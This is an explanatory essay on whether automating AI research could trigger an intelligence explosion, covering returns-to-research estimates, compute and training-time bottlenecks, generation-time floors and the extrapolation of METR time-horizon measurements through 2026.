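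A September 2026 working paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, has higher central values, which Li and colleagues quote as λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Their ratio, r, is about 1.39. The paper builds on Ho and Whitfill's estimates, so it supports an r above 1 less strongly than a new measurement would. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the errors in λ and β largely cancel in the ratio.

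Even if they do, the ratio alone doesn't determine the date. Li and colleagues calculate that, from a starting pace equal to one doubling every 4.5 months, the quoted values lead to infinity in about 17 months. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but double the wait. When they let improvements arrive at random intervals, the threshold stays at r = 1 but the date varies. If each improvement makes software 1% more efficient, 90% of the outcomes fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles its efficiency, that range is 10 to 32 months.

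Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments than more statistical analysis of old papers. A company could randomly assign its researchers computing budgets of different sizes and compare how much each researcher improves the software, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The second experiment is so expensive at the largest scale that only a few companies can afford it.

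Some developers already plan for the possibility that r is above 1. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list a runaway feedback loop among Google DeepMind's working assumptions. They consider it plausible, citing research on economic growth models. The evidence above doesn't support a much stronger claim.

### Feedback through chips and money

In the calculation with L = CA, software research has to sustain the acceleration by itself. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect software research to the rest of the economy. In their model, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, so better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more machine researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output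 further. In Solomonoff's equations, machines improved hardware, but the budget R did not grow.

Growth becomes explosive in this model when the loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so no single sector needs an r above 1. A much simpler calculation than the model's shows how the effects add up. It treats machine labour as software efficiency times chip performance. If machines do all the software research and r for software is 0.7, then 1% more machine labour eventually yields 0.7% better software. If they also do 5% of the research on chips, where r is about 5, the same 1% also yields 0.25% better chip performance. Together these gains raise machine labour by 0.95%, which is less than the original 1%, so the loop slowly dies out. If machines also do 5% of the work in the rest of the economy, and companies spend the extra output on chips, that adds another 0.05% and the total just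 reaches the 1% threshold.

In this example, a sector with high returns matters even when machines do very little of its research. The example also shows why an estimate of r for software alone, whether above or below 1, is not enough to determine whether overall growth will accelerate.

Davidson and his co-authors ran a simple simulation with numbers chosen to match recent trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model becomes infinite within six years. The 5% is modest, but no company has come close to handing over all its software research, so the six years are a conditional projection. They find that the result holds even with bottlenecks, tasks that machines cannot yet do and that hold up everything else, provided that machines take over those tasks fast enough. How fast that will happen is one of the main things a forecaster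 would like to know. The projection also depends on recent trends that are themselves uncertain, including the doubling time of software efficiency.

### Counting a machine as a researcher

Jones used L for the number of researchers, whom he could treat as roughly alike. L is much harder to define for machines, because better software may let a company run more copies of the same machine or may produce a machine that does better research. The equation L = CA strictly covers only the copies. As Ho and Whitfill point out, the equation is exact if A measures the efficiency of running a model. If A measures the efficiency of training one, the equation holds only if a machine trained with twice the computing power counts as two researchers, and there is no good evidence that it does.

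More copies alone may add little to AI research. An unlimited supply of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have contributed almost nothing. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence could change the estimates of r in two ways. If intelligence matters a lot in research, smarter machines would raise r. But if A should measure intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly than measured efficiency, which would lower r.

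Eliezer Yudkowsky had concentrated on this problem in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), a long essay about what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets from a given improvement in its own thinking. He compared this return to the average number of further fissions that each fission causes in a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows if it is above one. Economic data worried him because they come from centuries in which human brains hardly changed, so they show what happens when more people, with better tools, do research. For evidence about better brains, he turned to the evolution of humans from earlier apes, where he saw no sign that improvements had become harder to find. His objection to the economic data applies to every estimate of r in the previous pages. However, the evolutionary evidence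 is too imprecise to replace those estimates, since nobody can express it as a λ or a β, and natural selection doesn't work on problems the way a research team does.

Machines also differ from people in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses how much faster work speeds up progress. Anthropic had reported that its staff were about four times as productive with its model Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that uplift, or roughly fortyfold. The Redwood writer guessed that people working five times as fast would be enough. If progress depends on the speed of labour raised to some power, the Anthropic estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and the Redwood guess one of 0.43. Both are far below the 1.40 of Chan, Winter and colleagues. The comparison isn't exact, because overall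 progress includes the effect of buying more chips, which faster staff do little to speed up, and because making workers faster isn't equivalent to adding more of them. Still, the wide spread of these figures suggests that λ is at least as uncertain as r.

The same number of machines also speeds up research less when they can do only part of the job. If machines do half the work instantly and people do the other half at their usual speed, the whole takes half as long, however many machines there are. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began writing more of the company's code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. So L = CA is a fair description only once machines can do everything, including checking one another's work.

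### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that scores on public tests don't show how much machines are speeding up AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, add that such tests mainly cover software engineering and neglect tasks such as deciding which research ideas to pursue. They propose 14 measures to use together, including how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital. Two companies published their own figures in September 2026.

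In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reasonably kept the verb in quotation marks. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A share of the work also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26% took no human time and the rest took as much as before, the same staff would get through about 35% more. If Claude mostly led projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, the gain would be smaller. The rise over six months is more informative than the level, if the ratings meant the same thing in both months.

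The other figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, and the tenth who used the most were each using more than $7,000.

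eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, including the time of agents that other agents start. It therefore measures how long agents ran, not how much they got done. Treating the 3.1 as researchers would make OpenAI's research labour 4.1 times that of its people. Progress would then be 4.1 times as fast under Solomonoff's law, and about seven times as fast with λ = 1.40. OpenAI makes no such claim and lists several reasons for caution. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than the year before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

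The most reliable way to measure what AI adds would be to have some people work without it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this with experienced software developers in the first half of 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. When METR began a larger experiment that August, many developers declined because they did not want to work without AI. Those who declined presumably included the people who gain most from AI, so the new results probably understate how much it helps. METR considers them unreliable.

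Another approach is to start from how fast AI systems improve and subtract the contributions of human researchers and of extra computing power. This works only in retrospect, because the improvement must first show up in a finished model (METR 2026). A METR team tried it at Anthropic over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 people. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (a year earlier, according to AP 2026). Faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) summarises the details.

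METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that machine labour already makes AI progress faster, but it has large gaps. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. METR also discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

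If the twofold figure is right, it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling progress would take a fortyfold uplift. The staff are unlikely to have become another ten times more productive within a few months. More likely, either faster labour speeds up progress more than Anthropic had thought, or progress on well-defined tasks overstates progress overall.

A single doubling of the pace also cannot distinguish r = 0.7 from r = 1.4, because extra research labour speeds things up at first in both cases. The doubling times then keep shrinking only if r = 1.4. Li and colleagues worked out how soon an ideal observer, who sees every useful idea as it arrives, could tell such shrinking from a constant pace with a 5% chance of error. They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. If each idea makes software 1% more efficient, the observer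 needs 130 ideas, which take about seven months to arrive, and has ten months left before efficiency becomes infinite in the model. If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs 17 months and has less than two months left.

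## The third premise: the loop has no minimum duration and no scarce input

Writers after Solomonoff asked what happens to the infinity point if each improvement takes time, or if researchers run short of something other than labour. The answer depends partly on the growth law, and Hans Moravec's laws are the simplest to start with.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities, the world's knowledge W and the speed of computers V. (Vernor Vinge was the mathematician and novelist who popularised the word "singularity" for runaway technological change.) Each addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. A fixed number of people working steadily then produce ordinary exponential progress in computing. If computers also contribute, in proportion to their speed, knowledge grows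 at

dW/dt = 1 + V

where the 1 stands for people. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), with time counted so that V becomes infinite at t = 0.

Machines contribute as much as people when V = 1. The time left before infinity is then exactly the doubling time for people working alone. If people alone would double computer speed every eighteen months, eighteen months remain. In Solomonoff's model with R = 0.1, 5.7 years remain at the same point, because somebody has to buy each new machine researcher.

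Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. But when he weakened the assumption to V = W², the model still produced a singularity. Growth became exponential only when he weakened it further, to V = W.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil doubted that feedback is that strong. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify a law in which knowledge, A, grows at a rate proportional to a power of A greater than 1, and he preferred A log A. He argued that when the number of internet users doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. In Ord's version for research, each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number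 of researchers because they learn a little from one another.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved a law of this kind. The solution grew faster than any exponential but stayed finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm in the law restored the singularity, so that the solution became infinite at a finite date.

Kurzweil's own model has a related weakness. It assumes that computing resources grow exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg asks why more knowledge would not also increase those resources, for instance by enriching the economy that pays for them. Any such feedback would again produce a singularity in the model.

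A single integral separates the two kinds of law. Suppose dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time to reach infinity is

T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If this integral is finite, the law has a singularity. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1 divided by the starting level. For f(A) = A log A, the integral up to a level A grows like log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but without limit. In the table, all three quantities start at 10 and at first grow by 10% a year.

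| Level reached | Years if f is proportional to A | Years if f is proportional to A log A | Years if f is proportional to A² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 16 | 9 |
| 1 million | 115 | 41 | just under 10 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,280 | 106 | just under 10 |
| Infinity | never | never | 10 |

Under the A log A growth law, the number of zeros doubles every sixteen years. This law and a few close relatives fall in a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and even a slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find could push growth out of that range. Ord says that the range would be of little importance if feedback were continuous.

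### Improvements come in rounds

Developers have to design, train, test and deploy an improved AI system before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the time each cycle of this loop takes the generation time, and argues that it matters more for a singularity than the size of each improvement.

Under the law dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time measured in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If the same feedback instead operates in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A is 2 after one year and 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. This growth is still very fast, but no feedback, however strong, can produce a singularity when each round takes a fixed time, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number and only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period.

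A singularity requires rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. If each round doubles A and takes half as long as the one before, so that the rounds take 12, 6, 3 months and so on, infinitely many rounds take 24 months in total. The right-hand columns of the table show the same rule with a minimum of one month per round.

| Round | A afterwards | Length, no floor | Finished after | Length, one-month floor | Finished after |
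|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 4 | 6 months | 18 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 8 | 3 months | 21 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 16 | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 1.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 5 | 32 | 23 days | 23.3 months | 1 month | 23.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours | just under 24 months | 1 month | 28.5 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 minute | just under 24 months | 1 month | 38.5 months |

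Without the floor, A becomes infinite at 24 months even if each round only adds 1 to it. With the floor, growth settles into an ordinary exponential, though one that multiplies A by 4,096 every year. (If each round only added 1, it would settle into a straight line.)

Rounds that shrink towards zero too slowly don't produce a singularity either. If round n takes 12/n months, the first five rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and a million take more than fourteen. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date.

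Forecasters usually watch the doubling time, which can mislead them here. In the example with yearly rounds, A doubles about eleven times during the fifth year and almost twenty-two times during the sixth. The doubling time falls towards zero, but the generation time stays at one year and there is no singularity.

People also take time to reproduce. Sandberg describes a later version of von Foerster's curve that includes this delay. In that version, the singularity disappears and growth starts to slow around the year 2000.

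### Floors, ceilings and what an observer could tell

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Improving the methods used for a model's main training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that feeds it instructions and tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes a system good at research, and improvements to it soon run out if everything else stays the same.

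He therefore sketches an explosion with four phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As machines take over, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally the system nears a ceiling and the curve flattens. A model with a singularity could describe the second phase well but fail completely in the third.

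The ceiling could be low or very high. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn facts about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system. Progress might stop well before those limits because of constraints on silicon chips, neural networks, or the available training data. Ord also allows that the first systems might have flaws that stop progress early.

A ceiling affects how high growth goes much more than when it happens. In the opening section's example, dA/dt = 0.1A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite after ten years. Multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/1,000) imposes a ceiling of 1,000. A then reaches half the ceiling after 10.05 years, about eighteen days after the original curve becomes infinite. With a ceiling of only 10, it reaches half after 10.2 years. A forecaster who ignored the ceiling would get the timing nearly right in both cases, but would not know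 whether A would grow tenfold or a thousandfold.

None of this is easy to detect while growth is under way. Whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite depends on f at every level up to infinity, and measurements cover only the levels already reached. Suppose a capability measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, A grows like e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is about 1,300-fold after a year and three trillion-fold after two, but it never becomes infinite. Similarly, an observer who had seen rounds of 12 and 6 months could not tell whether the next would take 3 months, because each round halves, or 4, because round n takes 12/n months. Only the halving rule leads to a singularity.

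Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion. He would add evidence about how those returns are changing and how far generation times can fall, and he suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times. The detection experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests a need for more evidence. Their ideal observer knew in advance how strong any acceleration would be. If it could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observed ideas would be enough to tell whether there was any.

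### Scarce computing power

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. If machines supply a thousand times as much research labour but the stock of chips stays the same, most of those researchers may be waiting for a turn. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists often write the relationship as

E = [γL^ρ + (1 − γ)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

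Here E is research effort, L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and γ (gamma) is the weight on labour. The important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher. At σ = 0 the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. The table gives research effort, as a multiple of its starting value, when K stays fixed and γ is one half. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes L^γ K^(1 − γ).)

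| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | unlimited |

If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit no matter how many machines work on the problem. Under Jones's law, limited effort cannot produce growth faster than exponential, so software alone cannot produce a singularity, whatever the returns ratio r. The threshold for a singularity is still r = 1 if σ is above 1.

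In the borderline case, σ = 1, the threshold for r rises to 1/γ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for technological progress in general and sets γ at 0.7, labour's share of American spending on research and development. If the same weight held for AI software, r would have to exceed 1.43. Ho and Whitfill's weight of one third for staff would raise the threshold to 3, which is equivalent to dividing r by three, as they do.

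*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimates of σ for leading AI companies, but its two models produce conflicting results. In the baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments (those on the scale of the leading AI models), σ is close to zero.

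An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose the price of computing relative to wages falls by a factor of four, and a company responds by giving each researcher sixteen times as much computing. Since 16 is 4², σ appears to be 2. But suppose a frontier experiment now also needs sixteen times as much computing. Each researcher then runs as many of these experiments as before, although each one costs four times as much relative to wages. The ratio of experiments to researchers has not changed despite the large change in price, so σ appears to be zero.

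The baseline is therefore the better guide if researchers can learn enough from inexpensive experiments on small models, and the alternative is better if they must test every important idea at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited, so neither estimate is firm.

Eth and Davidson of Forethought give several reasons to expect that small experiments can teach researchers a lot. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Abundant machine labour could also catch bugs before an experiment runs, choose experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. Most importantly, with better software an experiment of a given size needs less computing power, so the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips does not. In the formula, K then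 rises along with L, which makes the bottleneck less severe.

But that last argument only works for experiments of a fixed size. Forethought concedes that past researchers may have kept finding easy improvements because growing computing power let them work at new scales. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would run out of new scales, and ideas might get harder to find much faster than before. Partly for this reason, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Until somebody measures how well small experiments predict large ones in AI research, limited computing power seems the most serious objection to an explosion from software alone. The objection is much weaker if companies keep buying chips at near their present rate.

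Human labour could also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. More efficient software supplies more machine labour for the other tasks, while more capable software shrinks the share that only people can do. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, and the loop might still run short of chips even if machines can take over every task.

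### The time to train a new model

Companies have to train a new model before it can do any research, and the main training of the largest models occupies big data centres for months. If every improvement required a training run that long, each pass through the loop would take months, however fast the researchers worked.

Forethought answers that better software can shorten training itself. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. They could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model larger. If they could repeat this forever, the runs would last 60, 20, 6.7, 2.2 days and so on, which shrinks fast enough for a singularity because all the runs together would take 90 days.

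It also assumes that thirtyfold improvements never run out, and that nothing else in the round takes a fixed amount of time. If testing each new model takes a week, the generation time can never fall below a week. Even training should reach what Ord calls an "unyielding finite limit".

However, developers could shorten training more than present practice suggests. Companies choose the length of a run by weighing an earlier finish against the cost of more chips. If progress were so fast that a model became outdated within weeks, they would choose much shorter runs. Developers can also improve a system without retraining it from scratch, by changing its tools or adjusting it briefly after the main training. Forethought concludes that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. That is plausible for a period of very fast progress, but it does not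 support the prediction that growth becomes infinite.

### Random ideas and fixed delays

Even if the loop has no minimum duration, a feedback model gives a single date only because it treats progress as smooth. In the last section's illustration from Li and colleagues, ideas arrive at random, and larger ideas make the date less certain. When each idea improves software tenfold, 90% of the dates fall between 7 and 57 months from the start. The chance of an explosion within the first year is then almost 20%, compared with practically zero when each idea improves software by 1%.

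For ideas that double the quality of software, the standard deviation of the remaining time is about 37% of its average, whether that average is nineteen months or nineteen days, so waiting does not make the forecast more precise in relative terms. A response that takes a long time to prepare therefore has to start early. A twelve-month response has at least a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion only if it begins while the expected time to the next doubling is at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, so one started then would have less than a 95% chance of finishing in time.

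Uncertainty about r widens the spread further, because the closer r is to 1, the longer the wait. With one illustrative range of values for r, the median wait is 17 months when an explosion happens, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years. The average wait is infinite, even counting only the cases that explode, so a forecaster cannot get a meaningful average date from such a model.

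Li and colleagues then add a fixed delay between finishing better software and using it for research. The singularity disappears for every value of r, however short the delay. If the delay is three months, the workforce in any three-month period runs on software finished before the period began, so its size is already settled and finite. A finite workforce makes finite progress, which determines the size of the workforce for the next three months, and the same reasoning applies to every later period.

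Growth with the delay is still very fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a millionfold would have improved a trillionfold about half a year later. The proof requires the delay to apply to all of the feedback. If some improvements took effect instantly, the singularity could return, but only if those improvements could sustain the whole loop by themselves, and it is hard to believe that something like a scaffold could do that.

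A company could also limit research labour deliberately. In the version without a delay, permanently moving half of the machine researchers to other work, such as safety, only postpones the infinity from about 17 months to about 44. To get exponential growth instead of a singularity, the company would have to keep raising that share as the software improves, to 47% when the software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

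### Fast growth without a singularity

Solomonoff's own model can include a minimum duration. Suppose that, in the case R = 0.1, machine researchers speed up progress as before, but chipmakers always need at least one year to halve the cost of computing. The halving time reaches that limit after 8.1 years, when the research community is four times its original size. From then on the cost halves once a year, and nothing becomes infinite.

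Solomonoff's conclusions about society require only that the community grow to a hundred times its original size, not that it become infinite. His equations produce that growth after 10.9 years, or after 13.7 years with the one-year floor and about 18 with a two-year floor. Even if machine researchers never speed up the fall in prices, and the cost of computing keeps halving every four years, ten million dollars a year still buys a hundredfold community within 30 years. The feedback brings that date forward by less than two decades, because most of the growth comes from cheap computing and the ability to copy a trained machine.

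*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar reply about delays. It says several years might pass before more AI research effort produces new technology, but predicts that this would postpone, not prevent, a century's worth of progress in a decade. This is right if the delay occurs only once, at the beginning, but a delay of several years in every round of the loop would permanently limit the pace.

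Ord's argument weakens the case for a singularity more than any other, but he doesn't find the result reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, the growth curve would keep the same shape. This wouldn't be an explosion by any definition in his paper, but companies and governments would have one year to respond to progress that would have taken a decade at the old pace.

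## Extrapolating measured ability

A forecaster who can't settle the value of r, or how short a round of research can get, may prefer to leave research out of the model. They can instead measure what AI systems can do, plot the results against the date and extend the line, as the chess forecasters of the 1980s did. The growth law is whatever curve fits the points. If feedback has already sped up progress, its effect is in the data and nobody has to estimate it. But forecasters can't use the curve to predict when the causes of progress will change.

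Most tests cannot support such a curve for long. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, illustrates the usual pattern with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Scores rise quickly, then level off as the best systems approach full marks. This would happen even if AI kept improving at the same pace, so a long-running forecast needs a measure with no upper limit.

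### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper, proposed measuring an AI system's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task that the system has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

The researchers started by timing people on 170 tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, and estimated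 the length of 21 tasks that had no usable time.

AI systems then tried each task about eight times, with the same tools as the people, and a program scored every attempt. Kwa and colleagues turned the scores into successes and failures and fitted a logistic curve for each system:

P = 1/(1 + (d/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success on a task of length d, h is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When d equals h, P is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model in early 2025, had an h of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. These two points make b almost exactly 1, so its chance of success was close to h/(h + d). That is 98% for a one-minute task, 33% for a two-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task. For 99% reliability, the task would have to take about 36 seconds. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't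 mean that anyone can safely leave the system to do an hour's work. (Kwa and colleagues did not measure such high success rates, which would take far more tasks and almost no scoring errors.)

Finally, they plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025 the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling every 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249). They trusted this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every system's horizon together. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting models use time horizons as an input, called the benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

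### One horizon, two doubling times

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is what each doubling time implies for later dates, starting from 27 hours:

| Horizon | Doubling every 212 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
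|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | June 2030 | October 2028 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | July 2033 | May 2030 |

The disagreement grows from under a year to more than three years as the target rises. An error in the starting value matters much less. If the true horizon in November 2026 was half that value, every date would be later by one doubling time, which is at most seven months.

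The older rate underpredicted growth even over a short period. Starting from one hour in March 2025, it gives between seven and eight hours for November 2026, about a quarter of the measured 27 hours. Between those dates the measured horizon doubled every four months or slightly longer, which is slower than METR's new rate, but the 1-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks.

Forecasters could choose among several doubling times. Kwa and colleagues had also tried using only models from 2024, but thought there was too little data to extrapolate from. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave separate rates for 2024 and for 2025 up to that point in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) used METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a system completes four times out of five.

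| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 7.0 months |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 3.4 months |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 only | 6.1 months |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | 4.4 months |
| *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* | 2019 to November 2025, 80% success | 6.8 months |

The estimates from short periods came closer to the present rate, but one of the two estimates for 2024 was almost twice the other, so nobody could have relied on them.

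In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original 24, though the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

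Kwa and colleagues had listed reasons why the rate might change. Training models to take many steps towards a goal might raise it permanently or give it a single boost, and limits on computing power might lower it. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, as they now have. If the doubling time of 3.6 months already reflects feedback from that automation, later doublings may be shorter still. If it reflects a single boost from new training methods, the doubling time may return to something like seven months. The extrapolation includes no theory of feedback, but a forecaster needs one to choose between the two columns of dates.

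### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon of 27 hours, METR needs many tasks of roughly that length, including some that the system fails. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of them. The larger set lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 solved so many of the tasks that its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, models usually matched or beat the people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

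Harder tasks are expensive to test on people as well as to write. Timing two successful human attempts at each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, more than all the human testing in the original study. About half the attempts on that study's longer tasks failed, and at that rate the total would be about 8,000 hours. This would cost over a million dollars at the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an expert's pay. The longest tasks also often lack a simple definition of success, so a person has to grade them.

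METR's defenders can reply that the trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain, including guesses for tasks that nobody had completed. Systematic errors in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the doubling time.

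Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, less impressive than it looked. It doesn't affect the rise since early 2025, which has all been above 30 minutes.

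### Checkable answers and real work

A program scored every attempt in the original study, which ruled out tasks whose success is a matter of judgement. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Performance improved no more slowly on messier tasks, which suggests that messiness shortens the time horizon without changing its growth rate, but the study did not test this on tasks as messy as research.

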